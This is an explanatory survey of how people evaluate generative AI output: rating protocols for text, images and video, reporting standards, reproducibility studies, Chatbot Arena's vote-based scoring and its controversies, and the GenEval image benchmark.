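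A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. In the 2025 study of voice clones, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench* (2026), which used another speech system, listeners judged them to be different people in 41% of responses.

Being indistinguishable from human work does not measure quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers identified the source of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time but rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. A system can also seem more human by being less useful. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate included instructions to keep answers very short and not to show wide knowledge. Some judges in the same experiment chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

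Scoring a model by whether people think a human made its output can penalise improvement. Russell and colleagues' experienced readers treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI, so a model could score lower by making fewer mistakes than people do. In 2021, Clark and colleagues recommended that evaluators look instead at whether a text is useful, for example by asking people to rate how helpful a model's advice is or to write a story with the model's help.

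## Written standards for text, image and video evaluation, 2020–2026

Advice to judge texts by their usefulness only helps if evaluators agree on what usefulness means, and for two decades they often didn't. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviews 165 papers with human evaluations, published from 2000 to 2019 at specialist conferences on text generation. Usefulness for a task was one of the two qualities these papers evaluated most often, but some called it "usability" and others "readability".

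Several research groups have since written common standards. Some set out how to run an evaluation, so that other teams can copy it. Others list what a paper should report about an evaluation, whatever its design.

### One name for many criteria, and many names for one

The 165 papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 different names. Howcroft and colleagues compared the definitions and the questions put to raters, grouped those that amounted to the same thing, and arrived at 71 distinct criteria. Some of the commonest names covered many of them, alone or in combination:

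| Name in the papers | Different meanings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | grammaticality; readability; resemblance to human writing |
| Readability | 10 | fluency; overall quality; usefulness for a task |
| Coherence | 8 | good ordering; appropriate content; fluency with grammaticality |
| Naturalness | 6 | clarity; resemblance to human writing |

Papers also used different names for the same criterion. Those that checked whether a text's content was correct, given the system's input, called this "accuracy", "correctness", "informativeness" or "clarity". Readers can't compare a fluency score of 4.2 in one paper with a 3.9 in another, because one team may have asked about grammar and the other about whether a person could have written the text.

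Often the papers didn't say enough to settle the matter. They didn't define what was being rated in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and they omitted the question put to raters in 311. Fifty of the questions they did describe covered two or more criteria at once, such as how grammatical and readable a text was. Raters who care more about grammar will answer that question differently from raters who care more about ease of reading.

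The figure of 71 is uncertain. When nine members of the team classified criteria independently in a trial, their agreement was only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Working in pairs raised it to 0.19. The team improved its guidelines afterwards, but in the trial specialists had often disagreed about what a paper's authors had measured, even though they could read the whole paper.

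### GENIE: one protocol for many text systems

Khashabi and colleagues introduced the GENIE platform in 2021 to have everyone use the same protocol. Developers could upload their model's outputs at any time, instead of waiting for an annual contest like WMT. GENIE then sent the outputs to workers on Mechanical Turk with fixed instructions and a five-point scale, and published the average score with a margin of error. It covered German-to-English translation, news summaries, school science questions and explanations of everyday events.

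Much of the design was meant to make results repeatable. Every submission to a task was evaluated on the same random subset of test items, and the work was always posted on a weekday at 10 a.m. Pacific time. One item in ten was a hidden check on workers. Half of the checks showed a human answer to the question, and half showed a human answer to a different question, which looks right at a glance but almost never is. When Khashabi and colleagues evaluated the 24 entries in one WMT 2021 task, the checks helped them find and remove five careless workers out of 88. In earlier trials, careless workers had completed up to half of the tasks. An evaluation cost about $600 for 800 short items or $350 for 300 longer ones.

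GENIE's repeat tests covered three weekdays, so they can't show whether scores would hold up over several years. Keeping the protocol fixed also preserved its weaknesses. For translation, crowd workers compared single sentences with a reference, a design that Freitag and colleagues questioned the same year. The best WMT 2021 system scored 75.7 and a human translation 75.2, each plus or minus two points. The two may have been equally good, but professionals had rated human translations clearly above machine ones among the previous year's entries.

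GENIE had ranked about 50 submissions from ten research groups by the time its developers described it. It is unclear how long researchers kept submitting after 2022. GENIE does not seem to have become the common protocol for text, since papers from 2024 and 2025 used a variety of designs.

### Fixed questions for generated images

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) was partly modelled on GENIE. It surveyed 37 papers on generating images from written prompts, of which only 20 included a human evaluation. Four of those 20 stated how many people had rated each image, and none reported agreement between raters.

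The protocol has three crowd workers answer two five-point questions about each image, one on fidelity (how real or AI-generated it looks) and one on alignment (how well it matches the prompt). The wording came from an experiment with 100 real photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Replacing general questions and standard labels with more specific ones raised agreement between raters (alpha) from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment.

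The choice of workers mattered at least as much. The researchers ran the same task with four sets of entry requirements:

| Requirements for workers | Agreement on fidelity | Stable Diffusion | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, with a good record on many tasks | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Also passed a short skills test | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
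| Adult, with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The workers recruited under the loosest entry requirements spent about half as long on each image as the Masters and scored Stable Diffusion more than a point higher. A later team that copied the questions but not the entry requirements could mistake that difference for an improvement in the models. Otani and colleagues chose the Masters, although Amazon doesn't disclose how workers earn that status and other platforms don't have it.

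Even when the wording and workers stayed the same, agreement depended on the prompts. On 1,000 captions of ordinary photographs, alpha was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment. On DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts, it was 0.13 and 0.19. Many earlier papers had used fewer than 100 images per model, and the researchers found that with so few images, the ranking of their four models could change by chance. They say in one place that a stable ranking needs more than 100 prompts, and in another that it needs more than 500 samples.

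Otani and colleagues chose absolute ratings because image models were improving so fast that any model used for comparison would soon be out of date. An automatic measure of how well images match their prompts already rated two of the four models above real photographs. But the standard raters apply to the fidelity question also changes, because they keep learning what AI images look like.

### Comparisons and rater training for video

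A year later, a protocol for video took the opposite approach. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, argued that absolute ratings are hard to give and too noisy. In their protocol, called T2VHE, raters watch two videos made from the same prompt and choose the better one, or declare a tie, on six criteria:

- video quality, which covers realism and beauty
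- temporal quality, which means consistency over time and little flickering
- motion quality, which means smooth and physically plausible movement
- alignment with the prompt
- ethical robustness, which covers toxic, unfair or biased content
- the rater's own preference

T2VHE surveyed 89 papers, of which 44 used only automatic scores. Most of the others relied on raters whom the authors had recruited, usually without training them. Only two papers checked whether raters agreed with one another. T2VHE therefore trains raters by giving them, for each criterion, a definition and two or three points to look for, each with a worked example.

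To test the training, the researchers compared trained and untrained recruits with paid crowd workers, who had received the same training. The table gives alpha on a pilot set of 200 video pairs.

| Criterion | Untrained recruits and crowd | Trained recruits and crowd | Crowd alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Temporal quality | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Motion quality | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
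| Alignment | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Ethical robustness | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Preference | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Trained recruits ranked the five models in the same order as the crowd. The gain in agreement after training shows that written definitions can help different groups of raters agree, but because both groups learned the same definitions, it can't show that the definitions capture what viewers care about. On ethical robustness, agreement stayed close to chance even after training.

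Comparing five models in pairs takes ten comparisons per prompt, so Zhang and colleagues skipped pairs with a predictable result. Raters first judge 200 pairs with nearly equal automatic scores. The software then estimates each model's strength, drops many of the pairs between models that differ widely in strength, and stops when the ranking has stayed the same for several batches. Each rater judged an average of 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000.

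The strengths come from a 1967 statistical model by Rao and Kupper, which allows for ties. If two systems have strengths a and b, then

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (θa + b)

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The tolerance θ is at least 1, and a larger value means that raters declare more ties. With a = 2, b = 1 and θ = 1.5, A wins 57% of the time, B wins 25%, and 18% of comparisons are ties. The software looks for the strengths and tolerance that best explain all the votes, so a system doesn't lose ground merely because it faced strong opponents, as it could under WMT's old win rate.

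The saving from skipping pairs probably depends on the models tested. About three quarters of the skipped pairs involved Gen2, a commercial system that was far ahead of the other four. If all five had been about equally good, the software would have found few pairs to skip. Skipping pairs made Gen2's score less precise, though its lead was never in doubt.

### Recording a study instead of prescribing it

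Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, noted that readers generally can't tell which evaluations should give similar results for the same outputs. They proposed classifying evaluations by their properties instead of by the names authors give to criteria. Shimorina and Belz (2021) turned this kind of description into a form, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (HEDS). It uses multiple-choice questions where possible so that readers can compare answers across studies. Each form describes one experiment, meaning a single design applied to one set of comparable systems, but it can cover several criteria.

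HEDS deals with the naming problem by having researchers answer three questions about each criterion. Is it about correctness, how good the output is, or a feature that is neither good nor bad in itself? Does it concern form, content or both? Do raters judge the output on its own, against the system's input, or against something external? For example, a check for grammatical errors judges the correctness of the output's form on its own, while a check for factual truth judges the correctness of its content against the outside world. Two teams that both write "fluency" but mean different things would often answer these questions differently.

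*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that evaluators can complete most of the form before a study begins, and selects 20 questions to answer in advance. They range from how the team picks outputs to whether the sample is large enough to detect a difference. Readers can then see which choices were made later. Some of these will be legitimate, since evaluators often have good reason to revise their criteria while grading.

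Standards for running a study go out of date faster than standards for reporting one because they depend more on particular models and services. T2VHE has raters check for flickering, a common fault in generated videos in 2024, but has no criterion for sound. Otani and colleagues' protocol depends on a status that one company awards. HEDS, a reporting standard, covers who the raters were and what they saw, which still applies when the models change.

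Reporting standards also need updates. HEDS had reached version 3.0 by 2025. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in papers from 2020 to 2025 using a 2024 classification with 111 entries, and had to add six. But adding an option to a form leaves the old answers valid, unlike rewording a rating question, which can make old scores incomparable with new ones. A complete form doesn't make two studies comparable, though it lets readers see whether they are.

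### What happened when other teams repeated old evaluations

ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in several countries, set out to test how well published human evaluations can be reproduced. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe how the first plan failed. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that looked suitable, then excluded those that only discussed human evaluation and those whose evaluations would cost too much to repeat or needed rare experts. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 contained enough public information for someone else to repeat the study.

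The team then wrote to the authors. Only 39% replied, and many who did had lost the files, usually because a student had moved on. The team obtained full details for 20 experiments from 15 of the 116 papers (13%). It picked six experiments to repeat and found flaws or errors in five. The project therefore began correcting and standardising each experiment before having two laboratories run it.

By 2025 the project had results for 26 experiments. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, measured how far the scores moved with a coefficient called CV*, the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. They treat values up to about 10 as good and values above about 30 as poor. By that rule, eight experiments repeated well, 13 moderately and five poorly. Five of the latest cases show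 how different the outcomes were:

| What raters judged | Format | Raters, original and repeats | CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | Best and worst of four | 7, 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Closeness in meaning | Better of two | unknown, 120, 120 | 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 1 to 5 | 5, 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Preservation of meaning | 0 to 100 | 6, 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
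| Factual errors in definitions | Yes or no | 2, 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

The readability experiment matters most for comparisons across years. The repeat used the same outputs and scale, but the three average scores fell from 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 to 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14, though their order stayed the same. In the meaning experiment, the order also changed, and one system dropped from first place to last.

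A repeat evaluation can support a study's main conclusion even when the scores differ. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an evaluation of fact-checking explanations in which raters ranked three explanations for each of 40 inputs. They found similar patterns to the original study, and their results supported its conclusions about the systems. The scores across the original and two repeats had a CV* (coefficient of variation corrected for small samples) of 28.

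Across all 26 experiments, those with more raters and fewer answer options tended to have more repeatable results. The average CV* was about 16 for comparative formats and 23 for absolute ones. The two least repeatable results came from asking raters to count things, such as repetitions. These are only tendencies, because the experiments also differed in task and criterion. The results may also overstate repeatability in the field, since they cover only experiments whose authors had kept their files and replied when contacted.

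A failed repeat doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because identical experiments can get different results simply by sampling different raters or items (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025). Where repeats conflicted with the original, the organisers of the 2025 task also used language models as raters. The models' ratings supported the original study in two of three cases and were mixed in the third. This is weak evidence, because the usual reason for trusting a model's ratings is that they agree with people's. The organisers expect the 2025 round to be the last.

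### What papers reported by 2025

If the reporting standards had caught on, recent papers should be much easier to repeat. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked this for papers on longer generated texts, such as dialogue and summaries, at the main language technology conferences. They defined 20 items that a paper could report. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand and used a language model for the rest of a set of over 1,800 from 2023 to 2025. The hand-read papers give these shares:

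| Item | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Criteria | 98% |
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about 50% |
| Reason for choosing the criteria | about 50% |
| Agreement | 46% |
| Where the raters came from | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 items and none reported all of them, even though Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on an item. They would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. The typical evaluation had three raters and 170 outputs. No team calculated in advance how large a sample it needed.

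Reporting shows signs of improvement. About a quarter of the papers in Howcroft and colleagues' survey didn't name their criteria, compared with 2% here. Half of the 116 papers in the ReproHum search left the number of raters unclear, compared with 23% here. These comparisons are rough because the surveys cover different conferences and kinds of text. Still, authors now seem to report the details that are easy to give, but omit much of what another team would need to repeat the work.

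Even careful authors make reporting mistakes. In an example paragraph about their own study, Mei and colleagues report 73% agreement on yes-or-no items, but their methods section reports 81%.

The share of this research that includes human evaluation is falling. At ACL, a leading conference, about 66% of papers on longer texts included a human evaluation in 2023 and 44% in 2025, based on screening by language models. Yang and colleagues found a smaller decline in their survey, which also covers translation. Such declines could partly reflect a shift toward tasks that rarely use human raters. Papers on translation and question answering, for example, were about half as likely as others to include a human evaluation. After adjusting for task, conference and use of model judges, Yang and colleagues still found that a 2025 paper was 14% less likely to include one than a 2020 paper, though this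 result was barely statistically significant.

The criteria have also changed. In dialogue research, the use of informativeness and fluency as criteria has declined sharply, and researchers ask model judges about helpfulness and toxicity more often than they ask people. In a sample of 50 papers, Yang and colleagues found that only 6% stated which criterion each automatic metric was supposed to measure.

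### One shared protocol or one for each use

One argument for a shared protocol is that a single careful team can do the testing for everyone else. Few researchers will test two wordings of a question or four groups of workers before a small evaluation. Otani and colleagues did so, and anyone can reuse their result and code. A shared protocol also makes it harder for researchers to choose, after the fact, the question on which their own system does best.

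The usual objection to shared standards is that different uses need different criteria. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that artwork may need questions about appeal, and that their protocol does not cover harmful bias. Mei and colleagues advise researchers to fit the design to the purpose of the study. Researchers already have this freedom and often use it without giving a reason. Only a quarter of the papers in that survey justified their criteria by citing earlier work. Mei and colleagues therefore ask researchers to consider existing criteria and scales first and to explain any departure from them.

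The two visual protocols use different formats. Otani and colleagues chose absolute ratings because they wanted scores that would outlast the models in any one comparison, while Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because they wanted judgements that raters could make consistently. The ReproHum results lend some support to comparisons and weaken the main argument for absolute ratings. If a new group of raters can lower every score by more than half a point, a 2026 model can't be compared with a 2023 one without linking the scores, even if both were rated on the same scale.

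That makes stored outputs and ratings at least as valuable as agreed wording. Otani and colleagues released their ratings for each image, so a later team could link its own scores to theirs. A team that needs extra questions could do this too, by adding them after the shared ones. At five cents a rating, three new ratings for each of 100 old images would cost $15 before Amazon's fees.

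## Votes between chat models, 2023–2026

While some researchers were refining the wording of rating questions, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, started a large evaluation that gave voters no criterion. Their website, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), has collected votes since April 2023. A visitor types any question and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one, declaring a tie or clicking "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

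Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they asked people only to choose between models' answers because getting so many people to follow the same grading rules would have been hard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

A vote doesn't show whether the voter cared about accuracy, tone or layout. To check the votes, the researchers had graduate students judge a sample of the same pairs, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. Each student agreed with the voters on 73% to 83% of pairs, and two students agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo only 76% of the time, while the two students preferred it 83% and 89% of the time. The voters got the order right but understated the gap, probably because they overlooked factual errors. *DSArena* (2026)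 describes a newer site that has voters compare data analysis reports and also asks for their reasons.

### How votes become scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths, here written R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the Rao–Kupper formula from the video protocol without the term for ties. The number 400 comes from chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger model should win 64% of the time. With a lead of 20 points, it should win only 53% of the time.

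As in the video protocol, the software looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. It can also compare two models that were never paired directly, using their results against shared opponents.

### Fresh questions and no top score

This design looks more durable than a fixed test. Visitors keep bringing new questions, so developers can't just memorise the test set. A new model can enter at any time, as on GENIE. Scores have no upper limit, because a model that usually beats the current leader will get a higher score. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) calculated that the average rating of the models people voted on rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024.

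A rating scale with no maximum can still fail to separate good models if the questions are too easy. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 questions from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. On the Arena scale, these win rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points. The figures are rough, with only 30 questions per topic, but they show how much a model's lead can depend on the questions.

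Some of the questions are also repeats. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-question conversations with models from Cohere, where several of them worked. About 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from the same month, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

### When the mix of questions changes

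The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot one strength for all questions. In reality, a chatbot may be good at code and mediocre at small talk. Suppose A beats B on 75% of coding questions and on 40% of all others, and neither model ever changes:

| Period | Share of coding questions | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 20% | 47% | −21 |
| Later | 50% | 57.5% | +53 |

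Model A moves from 21 points behind to 53 points ahead only because visitors ask more about code. If the site pools equal numbers of votes from both periods, Model A leads by 16 points, which doesn't match the result in either period.

The actual mix of questions has changed considerably. Singh and colleagues found that questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. Separate rankings for each language or subject reduce the problem, but each ranking has fewer votes, and the coding questions may still become harder.

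The organisers can also change the mix of questions. In March 2026 they began turning 10% of chats with a single model into comparisons, and in May they started counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new votes involve longer and harder questions and more coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been chatting with. The organisers added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which can remove the biases but doesn't restore the old mix of questions.

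### Voters become harder to please

The voters' standards have changed as well. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, one in 2023 and one in 2024. The share rose in all 14, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

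When voters picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024. The 95% interval for the change over the period was about two points either way. The share had fallen in the site's first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models.

Individual voters became stricter, which a change in who visits the site can't explain. Among those active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. People who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. Harder questions probably don't explain the change, since the share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English questions. Neither check is perfect, because the records identify voters only by network address and include tags for the questions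 but not their text.

Voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though most of the models in use by the end had higher ratings than any available at the start. Chen and colleagues largely corrected for the changing standard by using unchanged models as anchors. They measured the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes on other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

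A model's score can change even when voters' preferences don't, because the score also depends on how the leaderboard treats votes without a winner. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and the leaderboard counts every other vote as half a win for each side. The model leads by 75 points if 64% of votes are decisive, but by only 58 if 50% are. At the 2024 rate of change, the share of decisive votes would take about seven months to fall from 64% to 50%.

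### What happens when old models retire

Old models gradually disappear from the site, sometimes because their developers stop running them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the organisers had officially listed only 47 as retired.

A retired model can still be ranked against newer ones through the opponents it once faced. Suppose model M led an old model, O, by 100 points when both were active, and a new model, N, now leads M by 100. N is then rated 200 points above O, which implies that it would win 76% of the time, although the two have never been compared directly. This assumes that M's lead over O would be the same on today's questions. If people used to ask for travel tips and now ask for code, that assumption may be wrong, and nobody can check it while O is offline.

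To show the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 votes among four invented models on two kinds of question. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Halfway through, most questions switched from the first kind to the second. When D was retired at that point, the two were never compared on the questions that suited D, and the final order of all four models differed from the order when D stayed. Because the researchers chose the win rates, the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it has distorted Arena's.

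The calculation fails altogether if the models split into two groups that are never compared with each other, or if one group wins every vote between them, because no finite gap between the groups then fits the votes best. Keeping some old models in the voting would prevent this and provide reference points for comparisons over time. But visitors come to use good chatbots for free, and Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve their experience. Each vote that includes an old model makes the site a little less attractive to the people it depends on.

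### Taking style out of the score

By August 2024 the organisers were wondering why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high. LMSys' *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes a method called style control. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Each β is a model's strength. The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text, and each γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. The software estimates the strengths and the style effects together from the same votes. Each difference starts as a proportion:

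(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a difference of only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The software then rescales the four features so that their effects can be compared.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of the rescaled length difference is therefore worth about 43 points, so the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win 56% of the time. Removing these effects changed many ranks, as these examples show:

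| Model | Rank on all questions, before → after | Rank on hard questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The organisers calculated the new ranks from existing votes. Voters had chosen between whole answers, and the organisers decided afterwards that length and formatting shouldn't count. This changed the criterion from "which answer do you prefer?" to something like "which would you prefer if both had the same length and formatting?", a question no voter had answered. Because the organisers had kept the votes and details of the answers, they could recalculate old scores and publish both rankings. WMT could not do this when it replaced rankings with slider scores.

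Users may also have good reasons for preferring some styles. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. LMSys gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more accurate. Style control could then treat some of the accuracy as an effect of length and remove points the model deserved. LMSys planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

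The list of features has also needed updating. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and extended style control to cover emojis and sentiment. The same objection applies, since Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany a better answer. Style control can only correct for habits that someone has noticed and measured, and developers can train models to have new ones.

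### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which surprised users who found it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, gives the likely explanation that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one people could use. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The organisers also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the public version and revised their rules.

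Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the site before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten. These counts are estimates, because the researchers identified the owners mainly by asking the anonymous models who had made them. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped, so they could test many and release the one that did best.

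A company that publishes only its best score can benefit from luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. But a company could still publish only the higher score. If those margins are 95% intervals, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average until new votes came in.

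The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, and in one passage they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another they reported about 50 points from testing 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers objected that the result depended entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the simulated versions varied. The organisers' own simulation, which used identical versions, found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They added that this gain disappears as people keep voting on the released model.

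New votes remove luck, but the versions a company tests usually aren't identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. If that difference is real, more votes won't remove it. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is true only if the voters' favourite is also the best model for other users, which people doubted in Maverick's case. Willison also objected that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful information.

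Companies can also train their models on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained three versions of a small model on datasets containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 500 difficult Arena questions. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 65.9% with the most. The organisers noted that a language model had judged the comparisons, so the experiment did not measure gains in human votes. The results still suggest that a company can improve a model on Arena-style questions without making it better in general.

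The organisers rejected the charge of favouritism. They said their testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues asked them to publish every test score permanently and to limit how many private versions each company could test at a time, for example to three. The organisers instead promised to mark retired models clearly. They also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

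### Arena in 2026

The site separated from LMSys in September 2024 under the name LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026. It has separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web development, search, documents and agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Each model now has a rank and a range of ranks that its margin of error allows. If two models score higher than a given model after allowing for the margins, that model's range starts at third place. In July 2026 the organisers added a ranking for factual accuracy, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, so readers no longer have to infer it from votes.

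Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. AI companies can buy the service, which gives Arena a financial interest in good relations with the developers it ranks.

For agents, the organisers no longer rely on votes alone. The Agent Arena leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether the user downloads a file, asks for another attempt or expresses disapproval. Its steerability score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight when corrected would score 80%, while a model that made two and fixed one would score only 50%, despite making fewer mistakes and leaving fewer unfixed.

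By September the newest models needed so few corrections that the score no longer reflected their advantage. Arena changed it to cover every turn that can be judged, so getting something right the first time now counts. In October Arena made a similar change to a score for command-line errors, which had ignored sessions without errors. Many models' scores shifted, and Arena said it would recalculate earlier results under both new definitions.

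## Automatic scorers fitted to past human ratings, 2023–2026

Arena receives new votes every day, but most evaluators can't afford a constant supply of human ratings. They collect ratings once, check an automatic judge against them, and then use the judge to score new models for years. This assumes that the judge's scores will match human ratings of future outputs as well as they matched the original ratings. Some results suggest they may not. At WMT in 2025, the system with the highest automatic scores did not have the highest human scores, and in Otani and colleagues' image study, two models scored better than real photographs on an automatic measure.

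Repeatable scores do not guarantee agreement, as the SummEval ratings showed. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times on 97% and 92% of the answers, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, so the study provides little evidence about today's best judges.

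GenEval, a test of image generators, is a well-documented case of a judge that agreed with people at first and less so later.

### How GenEval scores an image

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wanted to check automatically whether an image contains what its prompt asks for. They filled in templates to make 553 short prompts for six tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
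| One object | 80 | a photo of a bench |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a dog |
| Counting, from two to four | 80 | a photo of three dogs |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a red car |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog below a bench |
| Two objects, two colours | 100 | a photo of a red car and a blue bench |

GenEval first uses an object detector, Mask2Former, to find each object and mark its box and outline. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 labelled types of everyday object. For counting, GenEval accepts only detections with at least 90% confidence instead of the usual 30%, because the detector otherwise reports too many objects. For position, it compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. For colour, it cuts out the object and replaces the background with gray. CLIP, a model that matches images with text,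 then picks the colour name that fits best. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. A model's score is its average pass rate over the six tasks.

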